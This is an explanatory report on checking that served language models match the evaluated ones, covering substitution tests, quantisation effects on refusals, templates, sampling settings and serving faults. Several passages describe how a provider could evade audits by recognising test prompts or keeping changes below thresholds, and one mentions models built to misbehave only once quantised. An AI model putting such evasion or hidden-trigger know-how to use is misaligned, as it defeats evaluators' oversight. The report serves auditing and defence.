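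Mixing makes a substitution harder to detect because the test measures a squared distance. If a fraction q of the replies comes from another model, the average reply moves only q times as far from the reference as it would under full substitution, and the squared distance shrinks to q² of its full value. For q = 0.2, that is 4%, so the checker needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect the substitution.

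Newer tests look for better evidence in each reply. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model picks each of several tools for the same task. Because there are few possible choices, enough samples will reveal any difference in those frequencies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relays, which resell access to other companies' models. Its test covers 16 models from ten families and estimates what share of the replies came from a substitute. This estimate would help a customer seeking a refund, but a safety evaluator would still worry about a share too small for the test to distinguish from zero.

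Some services also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token in its output. Cai and colleagues found these much more informative than text, although they also varied slightly between GPUs and software versions. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers they surveyed did not return log probabilities, and most of the others returned only some of them. A provider can also stop returning them.

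### Recomputing the tokens with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), removes most of the uncertainty by making the random draw repeatable. Servers produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A checker that knows the seed and the sampling method can work out which token the reference would have drawn at each position.

The common serving program vLLM draws a token by adding a random number to each score and taking the largest total. At other temperatures, it first multiplies the random numbers by the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the temperature is 1:

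| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| dog | 1.90 | 0.19 | 2.09 |
| fox | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

The reference's highest total is for "cat". The divergence score is that total minus the reference's total for the token the provider returned. If the provider also returned "cat", the score is 0. For "dog" it is 0.01, which ordinary rounding could explain. For "fox" it is 0.90, which suggests that the provider used a different seed, weights or settings. The checker caps very large scores, so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate the result, and then averages the scores over many tokens.

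The checker can feed the prompt and the finished reply into the model together and get the scores for every position in one pass, without writing the reply again. This also keeps the two computations aligned, because the reference always continues from the provider's text, even after a token it would not have chosen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, estimate that such a pass takes about 1% of the original work. Karvonen and colleagues report that it processes tokens three to five times as fast as writing them, which would make the figure 20 to 33%. Either figure is low enough for a checker to test a random sample of replies.

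To learn how much rounding to expect, Karvonen and colleagues first ran the correct model on different GPUs and with the work divided in different ways. They then made deliberate changes and used the AUC to measure how well the average score separated altered servers from honest ones. The AUC is the chance that a random batch of tokens from the altered server scores higher than a random honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models.

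| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, which some providers store in fewer bits to save memory. If false alarms must stay below 1% of honest batches, the figure for 4-bit weights drops to 0.977 at 300 tokens (a few paragraphs of text), but reaches 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. The small temperature change was hard to detect with this score. A variant that gives more weight to rare, large differences did better on another subtle fault.

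The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler, seedless check measures how improbable the provider's text is, on average, under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched the reference model's. Token-DiFR still detected the substitution, because a fixed seed usually leaves only one acceptable token at each position.

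A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The provider records some of the numbers inside the model as it processes each token. It multiplies them by a random matrix that the checker also has, which compresses thousands of numbers into a handful, and sends the result with the reply. The checker does the same with the reference model and measures the distance between the two results. The internal numbers reveal a change in the weights even when both models choose the same token. But the provider has to modify its software, and the check doesn't cover the choice of tokens. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it afterwards and send valid numbers. It would have no financial motive to do this, since it would still have to run the expensive model.

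### Who can use DiFR

Both methods require the checker to have the model's weights. Anyone can use these methods on an open model, and a developer can use them to monitor its own servers, but an outside evaluator with only API access to a closed model can't use them. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial alternative. The provider commits to its full-precision model and proves, for randomly chosen requests, how far the scores it used were from that model's scores. The method allows some rounding, so the provider can keep its usual floating-point software. Serving slows by about 1%.

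Token-DiFR also requires the provider to accept a seed from the customer and disclose its sampling method. At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so customers can test open models without the provider's help. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B this way, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was close to that of the researchers' 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference.

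It isn't always obvious which variation should count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct Qwen weights in a different program, Hugging Face's widely used one, the replies diverged about as much as with an 8-bit cache. They left these runs out of the honest group for their main results. A checker who does the same might accuse a company that served the correct weights, but would miss more real changes if the runs were included.

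### How Moonshot AI checks its hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies host them. After users complained that the hosted versions behaved differently, Moonshot began testing them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* focuses on tool calls, which are model outputs used to run another program, such as a database search. Moonshot sends 4,000 requests to each host and to its own service.

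The first measure is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. Suppose the official service makes 1,000 calls and the host makes 800, 700 of those on the same requests. The host's precision is 700/800, or 87.5%, and its recall is 700/1,000, or 70%. The verifier combines them into an F1 score, 2 × 0.875 × 0.70 / (0.875 + 0.70), or 77.8%. The second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. These are some results for Kimi K2 0905 on 15 November 2025.

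| Service | F1 score | Tool calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together AI | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

When Moonshot AI tested its own service several times, the average F1 score was only 84% and the lowest was 82.7%, because the model's replies are random. It therefore accepts any score above 80%. For another model, K2 Thinking, Moonshot's own service averaged 76% and the pass mark was 73%. A test whose scores vary this much can find a badly configured host but would miss many smaller changes.

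The likely causes had little to do with altered weights. Moonshot AI advises hosts to use current software versions, name tool calls as the model expects and force the output into the required format. Its own test of vLLM, without a hosting company, produced correctly formatted tool calls only 76% of the time. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes an attempt to match the official results, recommends using copies of the model with updated prompt templates.

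Moonshot AI has since expanded the tests. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) attributes a significant share of the reported problems to wrong sampling settings and introduces six checks. They include long mathematics problems, which reveal damage from quantisation that short questions can miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The company also offers hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before release.

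Moonshot AI competes with the companies it grades, and it compares them with its own service. But independent measurements also show that differences between hosts are common. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 endpoints for six open models with copies that Artificial Analysis runs itself. Twenty-four endpoints scored significantly lower than the copies, far more than chance would explain. The combined score has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, even though the index repeats some questions 25 times.

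### Comparing output tests with digests

Unlike a digest check, an output test sometimes flags a host that has the right file, at a rate the checker chooses. At a rate of 1%, a regulator who tested 31 honest endpoints once a week would wrongly flag about 16 results a year. With a lower rate, the regulator would wrongly flag fewer results but miss more real substitutions.

A digest reveals even a one-bit change, but an output test detects only changes whose effects are larger than the differences caused by rounding and chance. Someone who knows the test's threshold can keep a change below it, as they can with the tolerances for rebuilt quantised files.

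An output test, like an evaluation, covers only some prompts, and 25 passages from Wikipedia are unlikely to trigger a hidden behaviour. Token-DiFR is somewhat better here than a fixed test because a checker can apply it to real conversations, including any that triggered the behaviour.

A dishonest provider might also recognise the test. Half of Moonshot AI's tool-call questions are public, and most benchmarks are public in full. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could detect such questions and send only those to the genuine model. It could also serve the correct weights only at temperature 0, where customers can check most easily. To avoid detection, the checker can send new, ordinary-looking prompts from ordinary accounts. Guo and colleagues assume in their guarantee that the provider can't tell an auditor from a user. In one of their examples, a provider cheats on 10% of requests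 and each dishonest reply has a 1% chance of detection, so about 3,000 audited requests give a 95% chance of catching the provider. If the provider can identify the auditor, it may answer all of those requests honestly.

Token-DiFR avoids this problem if customers keep their prompts, seeds and replies, because the checker can then choose which ones to test after the provider has answered. But customers would have to show the checker their conversations, which many businesses won't do. They could share only conversations without confidential material, but a provider might learn to treat such requests differently.

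Output tests have a considerable advantage over digests because they cover the whole serving system. A digest of the weights would have matched on every host with an outdated prompt template or the wrong temperature. Sampling bugs also leave the weights unchanged, and one at Anthropic went undetected for weeks. Evaluators measure replies rather than files, so if a service answers the evaluation's prompts as the tested model did, the results apply to it on those prompts, even if its file has a different digest.

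A developer can combine the two methods by comparing digests whenever a server loads the model and using Token-DiFR on a sample of each day's replies. If the digests match but the replies diverge, its engineers can check the software and settings first.

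## What matching weights do not show about behaviour

Even if a developer proves that its servers run the evaluated weights, or a correct quantised copy of them, the evaluation results apply to users only if what the checker compared determines the behaviour the evaluators measured (premise 4). Rounding during quantisation can change a model's behaviour even when every step of the conversion is correct. A model with identical weights can also behave differently with different prompts, settings or software.

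### Faithful conversions that do not work

Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, and its official library offers most models at several precisions. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested all 305 files from 15 model lines that could write code and were no larger than 8 gigabytes. Each file first got 15 easy programming tasks. If a file solved almost none of them while more precise versions of the same model did well, Patodiya then gave it a full benchmark of 164 tasks. Seven files did not work. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion weights.

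The broken files loaded normally and produced text at the usual speed. When Patodiya prompted one for a short function that returns the length of a string, the output contained a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description, but no code to compute the length.

Five of the seven files failed even though they were faithful conversions of the developers' original weights. An earlier version of the study had blamed faulty conversion, which seemed the likely cause. Patodiya then rebuilt the five files from those weights, leaving out calibration data because the metadata suggested that nobody had used it. Four of the files were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and each matched its rebuild in all 434 tensors. The fifth, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, matched in all 197 tensors once Patodiya had copied the number format of 32 of them from the library file. The rebuilt files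 failed just as badly as the originals.

Patodiya next repeated the Qwen conversions with an importance matrix, leaving the weights, software and tensor formats unchanged. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 164.

| Format of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Library file | With an importance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106 to 113 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13 to 30 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76 to 89 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80 to 86 |

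The library's 4-bit version solved 132. Calibration therefore restored much of the model's ability in three of the four formats. It isn't clear why the smallest format recovered best. The related 1.5-billion-weight model still worked with the uncalibrated recipe, so nobody could have predicted the failures from the recipe alone.

So a file can match its recipe exactly and still fail. The signed manifest that Liu and Tsai propose could have described all five broken files accurately, and independent rebuilders would have confirmed it. Ollama's library still offered the same five files two months after the first test, even though total failure should be easy to notice.

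### How quantisation changes refusals

A quantised model that writes well may still have lost some of its safety training. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised versions of six small models with the most precise available version of each model. Nine of the quantised versions refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often, although their text quality fell by less than two points or improved. A company that checked only text quality would probably have approved all nine.

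Seven of the nine cases used AWQ or GPTQ, the methods that usually run on GPUs. GGUF files at five to eight bits changed the refusal rate by less than three points. None of the models had more than about seven billion weights, and other language models judged the replies, so the exact figures deserve some caution. However, a second judge model confirmed all nine cases.

Refusals can also become more frequent. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with three to four billion weights. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

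Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction, but only in a test where it had to continue a compliant reply. Kaya took the first eight tokens of that reply from a copy of the model altered to stop it refusing. Its share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 4 bits. The third model showed no significant change in either test, and neither did any of the 8-bit versions after correction for the number of tests.

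Kaya then looked for the cause. Quantisation adds a small error to every weight, such as 0.023 when 0.12 becomes 0.143. To test whether any disturbance of that size would affect refusals in much the same way, Kaya tried shuffling the errors among the weights and adding random noise. Both moved the models in either direction, by amounts that averaged close to zero. Adding the real errors at half their size moved Llama in the same direction as full quantisation. Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although a standard measure of how well it predicts text barely changed. The effect therefore depends on the particular rounding errors and not just on the number of bits.

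Bit-exact comparison is more useful than a label such as "4-bit". Kaya's 4-bit llama.cpp files did not significantly shift Llama or Qwen, while files from another program shifted both. Test results for one 4-bit file may therefore say little about another 4-bit file of the same model, but they carry over to an exact copy that runs in the same way.

Studies disagree about how quantization affects a model's safety. Kadadekar found that a GPTQ version of the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 refused harmful requests 21 points less often than the original. Kaya's GPTQ version of the same model complied with jailbreaks about five points less often than the original. Both results may be right, because the two GPTQ files were made with different software and Kadadekar tested plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

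### Small changes in large models

Large models seem to tolerate rounding better. Reflection, an American AI company, tested its 501-billion-weight model Beam in three formats, including the 4-bit version it serves, and reported the results in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Format | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 88.9% | 81.5% |
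| 8-bit | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| 4-bit | 88.5% | 82.1% |

Across 22 capability benchmarks, the 4-bit version scored 0.45 points lower on average than the original, and the 8-bit version scored about the same as the original. Reflection quantised only part of the model to 4 bits and left sensitive parts, such as the attention layers, at 16 bits, which probably helped preserve the 4-bit version's scores.

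Other developers' results also show smaller losses for larger models. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a 4-bit version of a 375-billion-weight model lost 0.6 points on average, and a 32-billion-weight model lost 1.1. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) also says that very large models have decent accuracy at 4 bits, while small ones often lose a noticeable amount. Most of these figures measure capability, and they come from organisations that want their compressed models to look good. Beam's refusal rates also combine all kinds of harm, so a rise in refusals for one kind could offset a fall for another.

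Whether an evaluator can rely on full-precision results depends on what the test measured. Quantisation usually lowers capability or leaves it about the same, so a test of dangerous capabilities on the original model is more likely to overstate the quantised model's danger than understate it. Refusals can become more or less common, so they need to be tested again on the quantised model. Kaya also notes that researchers have deliberately built models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantised.

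### Tokenizers and chat templates

A language model receives text as a sequence of token numbers, and it was trained on sequences in a certain format. The tokenizer and the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, have to reproduce that format.

Of the 305 files in Patodiya's test, 26 lacked a setting that specifies how to split text before turning it into tokens. Ollama uses a generic rule when this setting is missing. For one small coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, this changed 6 to 8% of the prompt tokens, mostly spaces and indentation, which carry meaning in Python. All 12 versions of that model did badly, including the unquantised one. But the other 14 files without the setting worked, so Patodiya doesn't name the missing setting as the cause.

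The evidence on templates is clearer. Two files of the larger DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B came from another site and had no chat template, so Ollama applied a generic one. The model often finished its answer and then invented further turns of the conversation. It solved 16 of the 164 tasks with one file and 18 with the other. When Patodiya supplied the correct template, it solved 98 and 101 with the same weights.

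### System prompts and product settings

A system prompt is the instructions an operator puts before the user's conversation. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Broader tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and Anthropic removed the line after four days, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

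The same account describes two other changes to the tool that spring. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. A software bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. None of this affected the API, so an evaluator who tested the models there would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

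### Sampling settings and length limits

Sampling settings affect the choice of each token. One of them, the repetition penalty, makes a model less likely to use tokens that have already appeared. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports that Ollama applied a penalty of 1.1 by default, and that switching it off raised a small DeepSeek reasoning model's score on school mathematics problems by 11.67 points. Solutions to such problems repeat numbers and symbols, so the penalty may have discouraged correct steps.

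The best sampling settings can also change after quantisation. *TempQuant* (2026) shows that adjusting the temperature can undo part of the distortion that rounding causes in the token probabilities. An evaluator who tests the original at one temperature and the quantised model at another would be measuring the combined effect of quantisation and temperature.

Limits on answer length can matter even more. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the same mathematics problems with different limits.

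| Longest answer allowed, in tokens | Answers cut off | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Short limits on reply length can distort safety tests too. Kaya capped each reply at 128 tokens, and Qwen often began with something like a refusal, then started to comply just before the cut-off. The judge model's labels differed from Kaya's on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the complete ones.

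The context limit is the most text a model can take into account at once. A service may advertise a limit of a million tokens while its developer has tested mostly short prompts. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its short benchmarks don't establish the quantised models' accuracy at the served limit.

### Output filters

Many services also check prompts and replies with separate filters, which may block a reply or send the prompt to another model. For example, Anthropic's safety filters diverted prompts from Claude Fable 5 to an older model. It is useful to test both the model alone, with the filters off, and the whole product, with them on, but a high refusal rate with filters on doesn't show that the model would refuse without them. Operators can also update a filter without changing the weights' digest.

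### Inference software and hardware

Pape and colleagues measured the effect of the inference software, the program that runs the model and produces the tokens. They gave identical 16-bit weights and prompts to five such programs and a reference program, and every program always chose the most likely token. On mathematics problems, the scores of one Qwen model differed by only 0.38 points, but the DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.47% in the reference program and 61.87% in Ollama. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 points between programs.

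Hidden default settings caused much of the largest gaps. Besides the repetition penalty, Ollama added a beginning-of-text marker to prompts that Pape and colleagues had already formatted. Removing the marker raised a Llama model's mathematics score by 8.34 points. Engineers can correct such defaults once they know about them. The remaining differences came from rounding and time-saving shortcuts and had no consistent direction.

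The software also sets how precisely to store the numbers it computes from the weights. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports tests that kept the weights the same and changed only the format of the key-value cache. A Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 71.2% to 65.9% with vLLM's 4-bit format for nearly all of the cache, but was 72.0% with a different 4-bit method. In *K2-Horizon*, too, the loss from one 4-bit format disappeared when the software kept the weights at 4 bits but stored the intermediate results at 8 or 16 bits.

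Hardware can matter as well. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes weight files with matching digests that behaved differently on two kinds of hardware.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults made Claude's replies worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes all of them to its infrastructure and mentions no change to the weights, so comparing weight digests would probably not have revealed them.

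| Fault | Period | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to mid-September | Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of tokens | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 |

The first fault sent short requests to servers configured for contexts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had a poor experience throughout while others noticed nothing.

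The second fault occurred on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Anthropic uses alongside two other kinds of hardware. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code.

The third fault was in the step where the server discards unlikely tokens before choosing one. Finding the most likely tokens takes time because the model runs across many chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method. For certain batch sizes, that method sometimes gave completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

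Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The first fault was also hard to detect while it affected only 0.8% of requests. If an evaluator had sent 500 independent test questions during that time, about four would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the fault had made all four answers wrong, the score would have dropped by only 0.8 points, well within ordinary variation.

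Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Testing on those systems matters more for premise 4 than the added sensitivity, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server would not have detected the misrouted requests.

### Configuration bits and chip revisions

Firmware engineers face a smaller version of this problem. A microcontroller can hold exactly the right program and still malfunction because of its configuration bits, a few settings usually stored apart from the program. These bits select, for example, the source and speed of the processor's clock.

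Suppose a program is written to send data at 9,600 bits per second with an 8 megahertz clock. If a configuration bit makes the chip divide its clock by eight, the program will send only 1,200 bits per second, and the receiving device will read nonsense. A readback of the program memory would still match in every byte. Some manufacturers' tools therefore store the configuration bits in the same HEX file as the program, so that the programmer can write and check both.

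The chip's revision matters too. Manufacturers correct hardware faults in later revisions of a chip and publish lists of the known faults in each. A program that works on one revision may fail on an earlier one that still has a fault. Careful engineers therefore record which revisions they tested, and programmers can read the revision from many chips.

For a language model, sampling settings and length limits resemble a chip's configuration bits, and the type of GPU or TPU resembles the chip revision. But a model server has hundreds of settings in several programs, some of them undocumented defaults, while a chip usually has only a few configuration bits, which the manufacturer documents.

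### What an evaluated configuration must list

A record of what was tested therefore needs more than the weights' digest. Some of the other parts are files that an evaluator can hash. The rest need a written description or, for routing, evidence from the running service.

| Part | What to record | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact file tested, and any quantisation during loading | Digest, plus the loading settings |
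| Tokenizer and chat template | The files, and any tokens that the software adds | Digests, and the token numbers for a few sample prompts |
| System prompt and tools | The full text, including tool descriptions | Digest, if the operator won't publish the text |
| Sampling | Temperature, repetition penalty and every other setting, including defaults | Compare the lists |
| Limits | Context length, answer length and reasoning effort | Compare the lists, and count the replies cut off |
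| Software and hardware | Program version, number formats for the cache and intermediate results, type of chip | Digest of the installed software, plus a description of the hardware |
| Filters and routing | Filter versions, and which models and servers may answer | Server logs, or tests on the live service |

Llama's chat template can insert the current date into the prompt, so the text the model receives can change daily even if the template file doesn't. Kaya fixed the date to keep the tests comparable. An evaluator should do the same, and hash both the template and the finished prompt.

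If the evaluator publishes the exact token IDs for ten sample prompts, anyone who runs the same model can compare them with their own in seconds. This check would have exposed both the missing chat templates and the extra marker that Ollama added.

Pape and colleagues recommend a similar record for research papers. For models that researchers run themselves, it should include the program version, hardware, settings and template, ideally with a copy of the software environment. For models behind an API, they advise recording the date and every parameter, and describing the results as valid for that time. Current practice falls well short of this. Of the 9,018 papers they identified whose authors had run language models locally, 2,257 offered no code, and only 36% of those named the program used.

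A company may not want to publish its system prompt or filters. It could publish digests instead, or give the full record to an evaluator in confidence. For short, predictable settings, it should add random data before hashing, as in cryptographic commitments, so that outsiders can't test guesses against the digest.

### Evaluating the exact configuration

The most direct way to satisfy premise 4 is to evaluate the configuration that users will get, with the same files, software, settings and hardware. The results then include the effects of hidden defaults and filters, as well as the effects of rounding that testing the quantised file alone would capture.

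Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, and in 2025 it had separate servers for short and long contexts, so one model could run in as many as six configurations, before counting the different system prompts of its products. Automated tests can cover all six, but experts can't repeat weeks of testing for each.

Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle. Between 4 March and 20 April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that lowered its quality and then corrected each one, making six changes in under seven weeks. A three-week evaluation would have been out of date before it was finished. Freezing the configuration for that long would delay security fixes and corrections of faults like those of 2025.

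### Re-testing after each change

Developers can instead evaluate one configuration thoroughly and run shorter tests after every change. Simple tests for severe faults are quick. Patodiya's 15 easy tasks take about 30 seconds per file on one consumer GPU, so testing all 305 files would take about two and a half hours. But such a test misses moderate damage. The 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed by solving 13 of the 15 tasks, but solved only 10 of 49 other tasks, compared with 28 for a 4-bit version.

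Finding smaller changes takes many more prompts. Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts measured the change in Llama's compliance to within about four points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a margin of one point would require about 16 times as many, or 6,400. Running that many is practical for short automated questions, but not for long tasks or expert interviews.

The comparison is most sensitive when the tester sends the same prompts to the old and new configurations and compares the overall rates. Individual replies are a poor guide, since Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The tester also has to score both sets of replies the same way. Verma used three programs to extract the final answers from the same saved replies and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%.

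Short tests work only if they cover the behaviour that changed. Anthropic tested its new system prompt for weeks before release but missed a drop in performance that a broader set of tests found later. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. A developer could run similarly broad tests when the template, the software or the number format changes, and bring back the expert evaluators when the weights change or the short tests show a clear shift.

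The baseline for these tests should be the configuration that the experts evaluated, not the one before the latest update. Suppose each of ten updates lowers the refusal rate by one percentage point, and the test has a margin of four points. Each update would probably pass when compared with the one before it, but after the tenth, the refusal rate would be ten points lower than in the published evaluation.
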